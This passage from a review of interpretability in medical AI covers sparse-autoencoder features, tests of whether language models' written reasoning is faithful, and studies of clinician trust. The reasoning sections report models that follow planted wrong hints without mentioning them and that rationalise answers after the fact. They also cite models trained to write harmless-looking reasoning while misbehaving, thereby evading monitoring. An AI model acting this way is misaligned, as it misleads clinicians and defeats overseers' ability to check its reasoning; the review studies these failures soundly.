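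The loss of accuracy can be far larger. *SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) assigned 50 diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. A strict bottleneck model, which predicts from 160 clinical terms alone, had a macro F1 of 0.164, compared with 0.711 for a strong black-box model. This is close to a worst case, because the terms' training labels came from keyword rules and the strict model was only a baseline for the researchers' own design. That design matches the black-box model (0.712), but the term scores it shows clinicians are not used to make the diagnosis.

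Butler and colleagues found that a readable model can also be more accurate than a language model asked for the prediction directly, without training it for the task. On credit risk, the readable model was right 69% of the time and the language model 51%, no better than guessing. On news topics, the language model was more accurate, at 90% compared with 81% for the readable model.

A fair test of HACHI would train a strong black-box model on the same notes and patients, using the data from after the first round, without the transferred children. On the original data, a black-box model could have scored very well by learning from the leaked scan results, and its lead over HACHI would have looked like performance lost to interpretability.

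## Finding named features inside a trained network

When a language model answers fixed questions about a note, people can read the resulting variables because somebody chose them beforehand. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers instead record the activations inside a trained network and try to rewrite them as variables that people can name, without listing the findings in advance.

### Rewriting a layer's activity

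At each layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers $h$ for every token. In ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes, the list has 768 entries. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list $z$, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j z_j w_j$$

Each entry $z_j$ is a feature, and $w_j$ is its direction, the list of numbers that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training sets $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and replaces the rest with zero. Training needs no labels and minimises

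$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which grows with the activity in $z$ and is often the sum of its entries. It matters less when TopK already caps the number of active features.

In the earlier toy network, which spread two findings over the same two units, the sparsity term favours features that match the findings. Two features, with directions (1, 1) for fluid around the lung and (1, −1) for an enlarged heart, reproduce every patient's activations exactly, and only one of them is active for a patient with fluid alone. If the features copied the units instead, both would be active for that patient.

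The same pressure can distort the features. If the autoencoder has room for a third feature with direction (2, 0), the sparsest solution uses only that feature for patients with both findings. The fluid feature is then inactive for these patients, even though they have fluid, so an inactive feature does not prove that a finding is absent.

### How a feature gets its name

This arithmetic doesn't name the features, so people name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most. With thousands of features, they usually give the job to a language model. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly. The model described the feature, put it in one of seven categories such as clinical or formatting, and judged whether it was related to death within 30 days.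 For diagnoses, it also chose a code from matching entries in ICD-10, the standard list of diagnosis codes, which kept it from inventing one.

A name based on ten passages is a guess that researchers can test on new cases. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a feature's name and 40 shuffled patients, half of whom activated the feature strongly, and counted how many patients the model sorted correctly. Wesp and colleagues used a multiple-choice test with five descriptions per feature. The judge ranked the true description first for 70 of 100 features in one image network and 83 of 100 in the other, compared with 20 expected by chance. These were the 100 features that had scored highest for having a single meaning, so the typical feature probably does worse.

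### CAST: subtracting artifacts from discharge notes

Mu and Chen's method, CAST, uses the features' names to clean up a network during training. The task was to predict from an intensive-care patient's discharge note whether the patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The data were 49,832 notes from 39,705 patients, and the patient died within those 30 days in about 1,830 cases (3.7%). A network could learn shortcuts from the notes' layout, for example if staff used a different template for frailer patients.

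The autoencoder had 8,192 features, 64 of them active per token, and learned from 200,000 notes. Mu and Chen had the language model label each feature three times. They listed a feature as an artifact only if all three runs called it formatting or a trace of de-identification, and none linked it to death. About half of the features that at least one run had flagged met this standard. They include line breaks, the brackets in "(x) yes no" and the placeholders that replace names and dates. CAST subtracts the listed features, $R$, from the numbers for each token $t$:

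$$\tilde h_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in R} z_{t,j}\, w_j$$

The layers below this point stay frozen, and the layers above it learn the task from the cleaned numbers. Clinical information that the autoencoder failed to capture passes through unchanged, but so does any shortcut it missed.

After training, CAST estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It multiplies the feature's activity by the gradient of the network's score along the feature's direction, which approximates how far the log odds would fall without the feature. Each prediction then has an audit trail in the form of a ranked list of named features. On 30 notes, Mu and Chen compared these estimates with the effect of removing each feature. The rankings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.976), although the estimated sizes were off by about 38% on average. This is good evidence of faithfulness, but only for what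 the features capture.

### What the comparison says about the price of readability

The table shows the results for one setting, in which the autoencoder read layer 11 of ClinicalBERT.

| Method | What a person can read | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 0.832 |
| Artifacts deleted from the text, then fine-tuning | Nothing | 0.855 |
| CAST | A list of named features, after the fact | 0.858 |
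| Linear formula on the frozen network's own numbers, minus artifacts | Weights on unnamed numbers | 0.835 |
| Linear formula on the features alone | Weights on features with names | 0.827 |

CAST is still a black box, though a better explained one, because the layers above the subtraction are as opaque as before. Its lead therefore doesn't show that a network can be made readable without losing accuracy. Its gain over ordinary fine-tuning comes from removing artifacts, and deleting them from the text achieved 0.023 of the 0.026 gain in AUROC. In the other three combinations of network and layer, deletion lowered the AUROC by between 0.002 and 0.019, while the same version of CAST raised it in two. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

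Only the model in the last row predicts from named features. It scores only 0.005 below ordinary fine-tuning, but 0.031 below CAST, the best black box in the table. About 0.009 of the gap to CAST comes from replacing the network's own numbers with features (0.835 against 0.827), and the rest from leaving the network frozen. This split is approximate because the two linear formulas combine the tokens differently. A formula with 8,192 weights is also much harder to follow than one with ten questions.

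The loss in performance depends heavily on the choice of network and autoencoder. On the same layer, the features alone had an AUROC of 0.728 with an autoencoder variant that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of text instead of for each token. With Clinical-Longformer, a network that accepts longer passages, the features scored 0.815 and CAST scored 0.874.

Mu and Chen also report that CAST is better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning. In the setting above, the Brier score was 0.088 for CAST and 0.091 for ordinary fine-tuning, but giving every patient the average risk of 3.6% would have scored better, at about 0.035. The predicted risks are far too high, probably because training gave the rare deaths extra weight.

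Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, though on coded records instead of notes. To predict death, they fitted the same kind of simple model to the sparse features and to the full activity of a small transformer. The last column is based on how often each code appears, without a network.

| Records and observation period | Sparse features | Full activity | Code counts |
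|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, first 48 hours of intensive care | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours of intensive care | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT, one year of outpatient records | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The loss ranges from 0.009 to 0.103, and in two of the three rows the features do worse than counting codes. The last row is based on only 41 deaths. When Sainsbury and colleagues used the whole hospital stay, the features scored higher than the full activity on MIMIC-IV, 0.997 to 0.975. But records of the whole stay include events such as orders for comfort care, which reveal the outcome. A study without the 48-hour limit could have concluded that readable features are more accurate than the full activity.

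### When the name and the feature disagree

CAST's main list of influential features includes number 6730, which is labeled "COPD exacerbation" (a flare-up of chronic lung disease) and raises the predicted risk of death. The appendix describes it as worsening or new symptoms, and its example passage contains "temp > 101.5", "worsening pain" and "drainage". That looks like the standard advice to surgical patients about when to call a doctor. If so, the artifact filter missed a piece of template text that was labeled as a lung disease.

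Other features in the appendix also look doubtful. A soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds is a healthy finding, but it raises the predicted risk more than any other feature listed. One feature that lowers the risk is described as the presence or absence of major surgery, but its example passage is only the section heading "major surgical or invasive procedure". The language model labeled about 79% of this network's features as related to mortality, so the label does little to separate illness from paperwork. When Mu and Chen blocked mortality-related features, predictions got worse. When they instead blocked an equal number of artifact features, predictions improved, so the labels are right often enough to be useful across many features. A clinician reading one patient's trail depends on the names of individual features, which are less reliable.

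The features also vary between training runs. Sainsbury and colleagues trained autoencoders from three random starting points, and only 21% of the features recurred. Two hospitals that trained autoencoders on the same network could therefore get different lists of reasons for the same prediction.

### Sparse features in medical images

Wesp and colleagues tested how well a few features could replace the full lists of numbers from their two image networks. Ten features recovered 87.8% of the AUROC for identifying anatomy in one network and 82.4% in the other. These percentages overstate how well the features performed, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. The ten features reached AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.75, compared with 0.91 for the full lists. The settings that gave features the clearest single meanings did not give the best predictions. They also found that an autoencoder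 could reconstruct a network with random weights fairly well, so a small reconstruction error does not show that the features mean anything.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, applied an idea like CAST's to tissue images from patients with prostate cancer, without having to name the artifacts. Two scanners had each imaged the same 8,141 samples. They trained a linear classifier on the sparse features to distinguish the scanners, then removed the features with the largest weights for one scanner. A second linear classifier predicted relapse within five years from the remaining features.

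The average AUROC on the two scanners was 0.684 with the network's original numbers, 0.693 with all the sparse features and 0.696 after removing 256 of them. Using readable inputs therefore did not lower the score here, but both versions used the same simple formula as their final step, and a more flexible model might have predicted better from the original numbers. On four sets of samples prepared in ways absent from the classifiers' training data, the score was 0.614 with the original numbers, 0.610 after removing 256 features and 0.622 after removing 3,500 of the 3,840. All the samples came from one hospital in Hamburg.

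Feature names are harder to check for images, because a feature can respond to several things at once. For a chest X-ray model, *MedSAE* (2025) describes one of its best-named features as "severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema", which combines three separate findings. This description predicted the feature's activity with 82% accuracy.

Holland and colleagues used sparse features to look for early signs of disease in 14,652 patients who had abdominal CT scans at Stanford. They trained separate autoencoders on the scans, the radiology reports and the laboratory results. Of 4,285 features, 397 were associated with at least one of 141 diagnoses made one to four years later, giving 4,463 associations. Of these, 69% replicated in new Stanford patients, 74% at a community hospital and 55% at the Mayo Clinic, where the researchers could test only the scan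 and report features. Sparse features are rarely tested outside the institution that produced them. Only 27% of the associations remained after adjustment for age, smoking, other features and similar factors, so many of them reflect general illness.

The feature with the most associations, I87, was linked to 96 of the 141 diagnoses, but nobody has identified what it represents. It responds to something around the liver, spleen and nearby veins, and neither earlier gallbladder surgery nor cirrhosis fully explains it. It could be a sign that radiologists have overlooked or a mixture of several known ones, and naming it would have hidden this uncertainty.

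### Clinical concepts inside language models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used diagnosis codes assigned by trained hospital coders instead of machine-written names. They grouped 8,617 discharge summaries by main diagnosis code into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory disease, then searched 11 open language models for features that were active on one chapter's notes and quiet on the others.

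The best single feature for a chapter separated its notes from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the five Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the six Gemma models. A regression on the full activity reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. One feature therefore holds most of the information about the chapter, but a chapter is a broad concept. Circulatory disease, for example, ranges from high blood pressure to heart attacks.

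To test whether the models use these concepts, the researchers added a chapter's direction to a model's activity while it wrote a diagnosis. With the correct chapter, three models gave between 1.1 and 2.3 more correct answers per hundred notes, and with the wrong chapter they did worse. The answers therefore depend on these directions. The result is weak evidence that the method could improve diagnosis, because the researchers supplied the correct chapter and then scored whether the text pointed to it. They argue that a hospital usually knows the patient's department, but this is a less exact hint than the chapter.

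Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, found a feature with no medical content that changes medical answers. MedGemma, an open Google model, sometimes gives opposite answers about the same chest X-ray when someone rewords the question. The feature, found in the model's 4-billion-parameter version, is strongly active for formal wording and barely active for casual wording, with activations of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". The word "evidence" produced high activity in a formal question and low activity in a casual one, so the feature was not simply detecting that word.

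Switching the feature off reduced the share of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off a random feature had no effect. This evidence is stronger than a feature's name and a list of examples, because the researchers varied the supposed cause and then removed it. But it is limited to one layer of one model. Cancelling the change in this feature fully reversed only 23 of 158 changed answers, so most of the problem lies in parts of the network they had not identified.

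Named features can also show why a system failed. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained an autoencoder for medical document search. For a query about laboratory monitoring for newborns on retinoids, which are drugs related to vitamin A, the search system ranked a passage without the answer above the one that had it, which came 23rd. The features for laboratory tests, retinoids and surveillance favoured the wrong passage. The feature for infant health favoured the right one, but the others outweighed it.

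### An audit trail that no clinician has tested

A clinician using CAST would see a few named features from one layer of the network beside a risk estimate, but not how the layers above combine them or what the autoencoder failed to capture. Mu and Chen trained and tested on notes from a single hospital in Boston. Their second test set, MIMIC-III, comes from the same hospital, and they had used 120,000 of its notes to train the autoencoder. Templates differ between hospitals, so the artifacts found in Boston may not include the ones that matter elsewhere.

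Mu and Chen leave clinician review of the names and the audit trail to future work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had two raters, a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student, compare the model's answers, but the raters did not see any features. They preferred the answer with the stronger concept activity in 56% of pairs, which is not clearly better than chance, and in 76% of pairs in the quarter with the largest differences in activity. One could test an audit trail directly by planting a known artifact in some of the notes, letting the network learn it, and counting how many clinicians notice it from the list of features.

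## Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answer

The feature names in a sparse autoencoder's audit trail are guesses made by a second program, whereas a large language model can give reasons for its own answer in sentences. It reads a discharge note, or in some versions an X-ray, and writes several steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a diagnosis or a risk. This seems to avoid the trade-off, because nobody has to code the note first and the explanation is in language clinicians already use.

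Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, classified 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 217 depended on the reasoning being a true account of how the model works, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Why the words can differ from the calculation

A language model writes one token at a time, computing each from all the text so far, including the patient's note and the reasoning already written. When it writes the final answer, attention can draw on the note directly, so nothing forces the answer to depend on the reasoning. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, the last step receives only the predicted concepts, not the image.

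*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three requirements for written reasoning to explain a model's answer. The reasoning must contain enough information to determine the answer, include any important information that passes from the prompt to the answer, and cause the answer. Reasoning can meet the first requirement but fail the last, for example if the diagnosis was in effect fixed before the model wrote an argument for it.

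A language model's calculation also runs along many paths at once, while its written reasoning gives a single sequence of steps. Barez and colleagues describe work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Some of its features did something like "add a number near 36 to a number near 60", while others worked on the exact digits. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A medical model could similarly diagnose a case because it resembles many in its training data, then explain the diagnosis with textbook physiology.

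### How to test written reasoning

As with heatmaps, only an experiment can show whether the reasoning is faithful. Researchers have three main options:

- **Change the evidence.** *TRIAGE* (2026), on predicting death in intensive care, alters the patient's data, has the model write a second rationale, and scores how completely each statement in the first one has disappeared. *CheXthought* (2026) includes a blunter version, which asks models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step without giving them one.
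- **Change the reasoning.** *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) edits one decisive detail in a model's own reasoning about an image, such as left to right. The edit has to be one that would lead a reader who relied on the reasoning alone to a different answer.
- **Plant an influence.** The researchers add a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

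### "Acute" becomes "chronic"

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, used the first two kinds of test on 14 models and four sets of medical exam questions, collecting about 364,000 outputs. One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reasoned about acute mountain sickness and correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness. The model began its new reasoning by stating that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", then discussed the acute illness and chose acetazolamide again.

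For the main result, the researchers changed a patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports" became "does not report") or replaced a word for severity with its opposite. They then recorded whether the reasoning reflected the edit and whether the answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edits.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning took up the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
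| Reasoning did not take up the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% figure comes from a simple rule that checks whether the new word appears in the reasoning. The rule counted too many passages as taking up the edit. When a language model judged by meaning instead, the figure was 74.3%.

An unchanged answer is weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning here, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A perfectly faithful model would also have kept its answer nearly every time. Xu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the reasoning's failure to reflect the edit, but the clinicians' finding weakens that argument too. If a patient's age has no bearing on the right drug, a good doctor's reasoning might not mention it at 45 or at 75. The mountain sickness case is worse than failing to mention an edit, because the reasoning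 restated a fact that was no longer in the question. A count of such cases would be stronger evidence than the 72.9%.

Two further tests avoid this problem. Damaging the reasoning, for instance by cutting it in half, deleting a step or changing a number, left accuracy almost unchanged (the median change across the 14 models was about zero). The nine ordinary open models also did about as well when they answered without reasoning. Some of the damage was mild, such as swapping two neighbouring steps, and the models always had the question in their input. Still, these models evidently did not need the reasoning to answer exam questions.

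The results may not carry over to the best current models. The open models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most dated from 2023 or 2024. The three commercial models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers had not stored those models' reasoning, so the 72.9% figure comes from the other eleven. Two of the eleven wrote only about 21 words of reasoning on average, which left little room to mention anything. The figure ranged from 26% to 96% across models. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, which had extra training in reasoning, had the second-lowest figure, at 51%. However, in another 36% of cases its answer changed while its reasoning ignored the edit, which is not much better.

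Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They leave open whether it misleads anyone or helps a reader check the answer.

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and had to quote the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

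The figure could be low even if the model used the clues in its written reasoning, because exam questions contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells. A model that used all four clues would still recognise the disease (Chediak-Higashi syndrome) if the silver hair were removed. Occlusion has the same weakness on a film with two nodules, because covering one leaves the other visible.

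Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they turned right answers wrong, and they take this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the models made few mistakes before the removals (ChatGPT-5 made eight), so the correction rate is based on very little data. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points after the removals.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models, mostly open ones, on 150 questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. The faithfulness score is the share of removals that changed the answer:

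$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{number of cited concepts}}$$

In the worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart, and the mother had taken lithium and misused alcohol. GPT-4o mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome. It gave the same answer without the facial features, so they counted as unused. Without the heart defect it switched to a sign of a blocked bowel, so the defect counted as a cause. Three of the five concepts counted as causes, for a score of 0.60.

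The average faithfulness score over all models and questions was 0.233. Correct answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.212 against 0.398), and models scored lower on questions they answered more consistently over ten runs. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards, so accuracy and consistency are poor indicators of faithfulness.

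The pattern is real, but random changes in the answers could explain it. The score does not subtract the changes that would have happened if nothing had been removed. A model that chose at random between two options would change its answer after about half of the removals and score 0.5, higher than any of the six. Wrong answers and inconsistent ones are often close to guesses, which would produce both findings without any difference in faithfulness. This may have happened in the worked example, where "DiGeorge syndrome" counted as a cause although the printed case does not contain those words, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. Easy questions probably also contain more redundant clues, which would lower the score for correct answers.

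Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers while sharing only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. But a single model's repeated responses to the same question shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts, so the low overlap between models may come mostly from differences in wording.

### Hints that never reach the reader

The evidence from planted hints is harder to dismiss. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, the three models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but followed it about as often as the others. When the hint went unmentioned, a doctor would have received a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis with no sign that a hint had influenced it.

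Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested the same idea on a larger scale, with three other models and 8,627 questions. They added either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that that answer was correct. Such errors can enter real records, for instance when staff copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history.

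| Model | Chose the wrong answer after an invented claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Visible responses that did not mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 14-billion version | 63% | 73% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 87% |

The last column comes from a subset of 1,153 questions and includes responses that did not follow the assertion. GPT-5.4, a former frontier OpenAI model, was the hardest to mislead, but it still followed a bare assertion about half the time. When the assertion came from an authority, it chose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often than without any hint, compared with only 4 points more often when the assertion came from the patient.

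A reasoning model produces a long working text and a shorter response that the user sees. The two open models mentioned the planted sentence in 81% to 98% of their working texts, far more often than in their responses. Linzmayer and Elhadad then tested whether another language model could spot corrupted answers. With false alarms held to 5%, it caught 78% of them from an open model's working text when told what to look for, and at most 32% from any model's response. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies with frontier models withhold the full working text, so a hospital that uses their models gets the less informative text.

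### Leaving something out is not always unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a calculation spread over billions of weights. If a hint changes the reasoning and the reasoning changes the answer, the reasoning helped cause the answer, even if it never mentions the hint.

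They measured this by mixing questions and reasoning. Let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model wrote without and with the hint:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with a probability of 10% when there is no hint. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Combining the original question with the reasoning written with the hint raises it from 10% to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points. In this example, most of the hint's effect comes through the written reasoning.

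When a hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of general questions. Generating more samples also made it more likely that at least one would mention the professor. With 16 samples, the chance was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting. The program that detected mentions found only 31% of them, so the exact figures are doubtful.

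Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same effect in medicine. They took 40 corrupted pieces of reasoning from the small DeepSeek model that never mentioned the planted sentence, cut each off at various points, and pasted the beginning under the question without the planted sentence. The wrong answer typically became more likely than not about a third of the way through the reasoning when the planted sentence was an invented clinical claim, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The planted sentence therefore influenced the answer through the reasoning, but a doctor could not have learned this by reading it.

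Zaman and Srivastava are right that when written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer, this does not prove that the reasoning played no part in producing it. This helps a clinician only a little, because the omitted influence may be the one that made the answer wrong. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring, and that a model may need the intermediate steps to solve hard problems, but they object to treating the reasoning as an explanation without further checks. They also cite an experiment in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning during training learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Training a medical model on how much doctors like its explanations could have a similar effect.

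### Predicting what the model will do with the next patient

A more practical test asks whether an explanation helps someone to anticipate the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Three of the seven datasets were medical, on heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Other language models then guessed what the first model would answer for a similar person who differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

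$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model, which suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model itself.

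This is the best evidence in favour of written reasoning, and it covers stronger models than most of the medical studies. But the explanations still leave out a lot, since even the best one removed only about a third of the errors. For 6% to 8% of the cases from the three models named above, every guesser was wrong after reading the explanation. A clinician who learned from such an explanation how the tool treats a 50-year-old could be confidently wrong about how it would treat a 60-year-old. The guessers were programs, so trials with radiologists are needed to find out how written explanations affect radiologists.

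### Patient records in place of exam questions

Exam questions are short, tidy and written to have one answer. In October 2026, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo looked for tests of whether clinical reasoning is faithful (*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). They found one study that removed reasoning steps, by Afolabi and colleagues, and none that did this for free-text answers about records that build up over time.

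*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests models that decide whether a patient's record meets the entry criteria for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then asked again. GPT-5 changed its decision in 59.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 65.0%. A clinician judged about 80% of the edits in a sample to be valid. Even if GPT-5 kept its rejection after every invalid edit, it would still have kept about a quarter of its rejections after valid ones. This is stronger evidence about the model's reasoning than an unchanged exam answer, because the edits removed reasons the model itself had given.

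*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes a fuller procedure for children's diabetes records. The procedure first checks that every value the model cites is in the record, which takes little enough computation to do for every prediction. For a random sample of patients, it then hides the cited evidence, runs the model again and counts a shift of at least 0.10 in the prediction as a change.

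In structured records, the evidence a model cites sits in named fields, which are easy to hide. In free-text notes, staff copy old text forward, so the same finding may appear in a dozen places and in different words. Getting the same answer after deleting one mention therefore shows very little about whether the model relied on the finding. A fair test on notes would have to find and remove every mention.

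## What explanations do to clinicians' accuracy and trust

An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping a doctor, and an unfaithful one can still help by drawing attention to something the doctor had missed. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to compare clinicians' diagnoses with and without them, because testing the model alone cannot show this.

These studies measure several things that are easy to confuse. Reported trust is how much clinicians say they would rely on a system, usually on a five-point scale. Accuracy is how often their final diagnosis is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, while automation bias means accepting the advice even when it is wrong. An explanation can raise both trust and accuracy while making automation bias worse.

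### How accuracy can rise while reliance gets worse

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly, and an AI system diagnoses 80 of the same cases correctly. The AI is right on 20 of the 30 cases she missed and wrong on 10 of the 70 she got right. If she accepted all of its corrections and ignored all of its errors, she would get 90 right. The table shows two more realistic outcomes, one where she is cautious about the AI's advice and one where a persuasive explanation has led her to trust it.

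| | Cautious | Trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice where she was wrong | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Rejects wrong advice where she was right | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Final number right | 78 | 79 |

The explanation has raised her trust and her accuracy, but she now rejects almost none of the system's errors, which does harm when the system is less accurate. Suppose that at another hospital it is right on only 10 of the 30 cases she misses and wrong on 20 of the 70 she gets right. With the same habits, the cautious doctor gets 68 cases right and the trusting doctor 61, so both do worse than the 70 they would get right alone.

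Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, list two measures from earlier research that separate these habits:

$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{own errors she corrects on right advice}}{\text{own errors where the advice is right}}$$

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers she keeps against wrong advice}}{\text{right answers where the advice is wrong}}$$

The cautious doctor scores 60% on both AI reliance and self-reliance, while the trusting doctor scores 90% on AI reliance and 10% on self-reliance. To calculate either measure, researchers have to record what clinicians thought before they saw the AI's advice, and many studies don't do this.

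How often clinicians agree with a system is a poor measure of how its advice affects their decisions. In the example, the doctor and the system agree on 60 cases before she sees any advice, because both are right. Campagner and colleagues analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely. In the study of MRI scans, clinicians stuck so firmly to their first answers that they lost some of the possible benefit.

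### What 51 imaging studies found

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. The table shows how many studies explicitly measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Better with explanations | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
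| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Results get worse as the outcomes measured get closer to potential patient harm, and far fewer studies measured safety than trust. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time, and almost none measured patient outcomes.

The studies are also small, with a median of 10 evaluators. The review gives a total of 861 clinicians, but this seems to include the 118 participants of its largest study, who were not medical experts. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they put every study with fewer than 10 clinicians in that category. Of the eight studies with a low risk, two compared diagnostic accuracy with AI alone and with AI plus explanations, and neither found that the explanations improved it.

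The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions probably overstate the effect of explanations. Some compare clinicians who had both AI predictions and explanations with clinicians who had neither, so the benefit of the prediction counts as a benefit of the explanation. The results for understanding have a different weakness, because many studies only asked clinicians whether an explanation was clear. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought.

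### What an explanation adds to a prediction

The useful comparison is between a prediction alone and the same prediction with an explanation. In a 2024 study that Ud Din and colleagues rate as low-risk, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added.

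The prediction helped each surgeon get about 1.3 more scans right out of 25, and the heatmap added another 0.2, which was not a significant gain. The heatmaps changed some of the surgeons' decisions, but 31% of those changes were for the worse. The review counts this study among the 23 that were positive for diagnostic decisions because accuracy was 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap, compared with 82.5% with neither.

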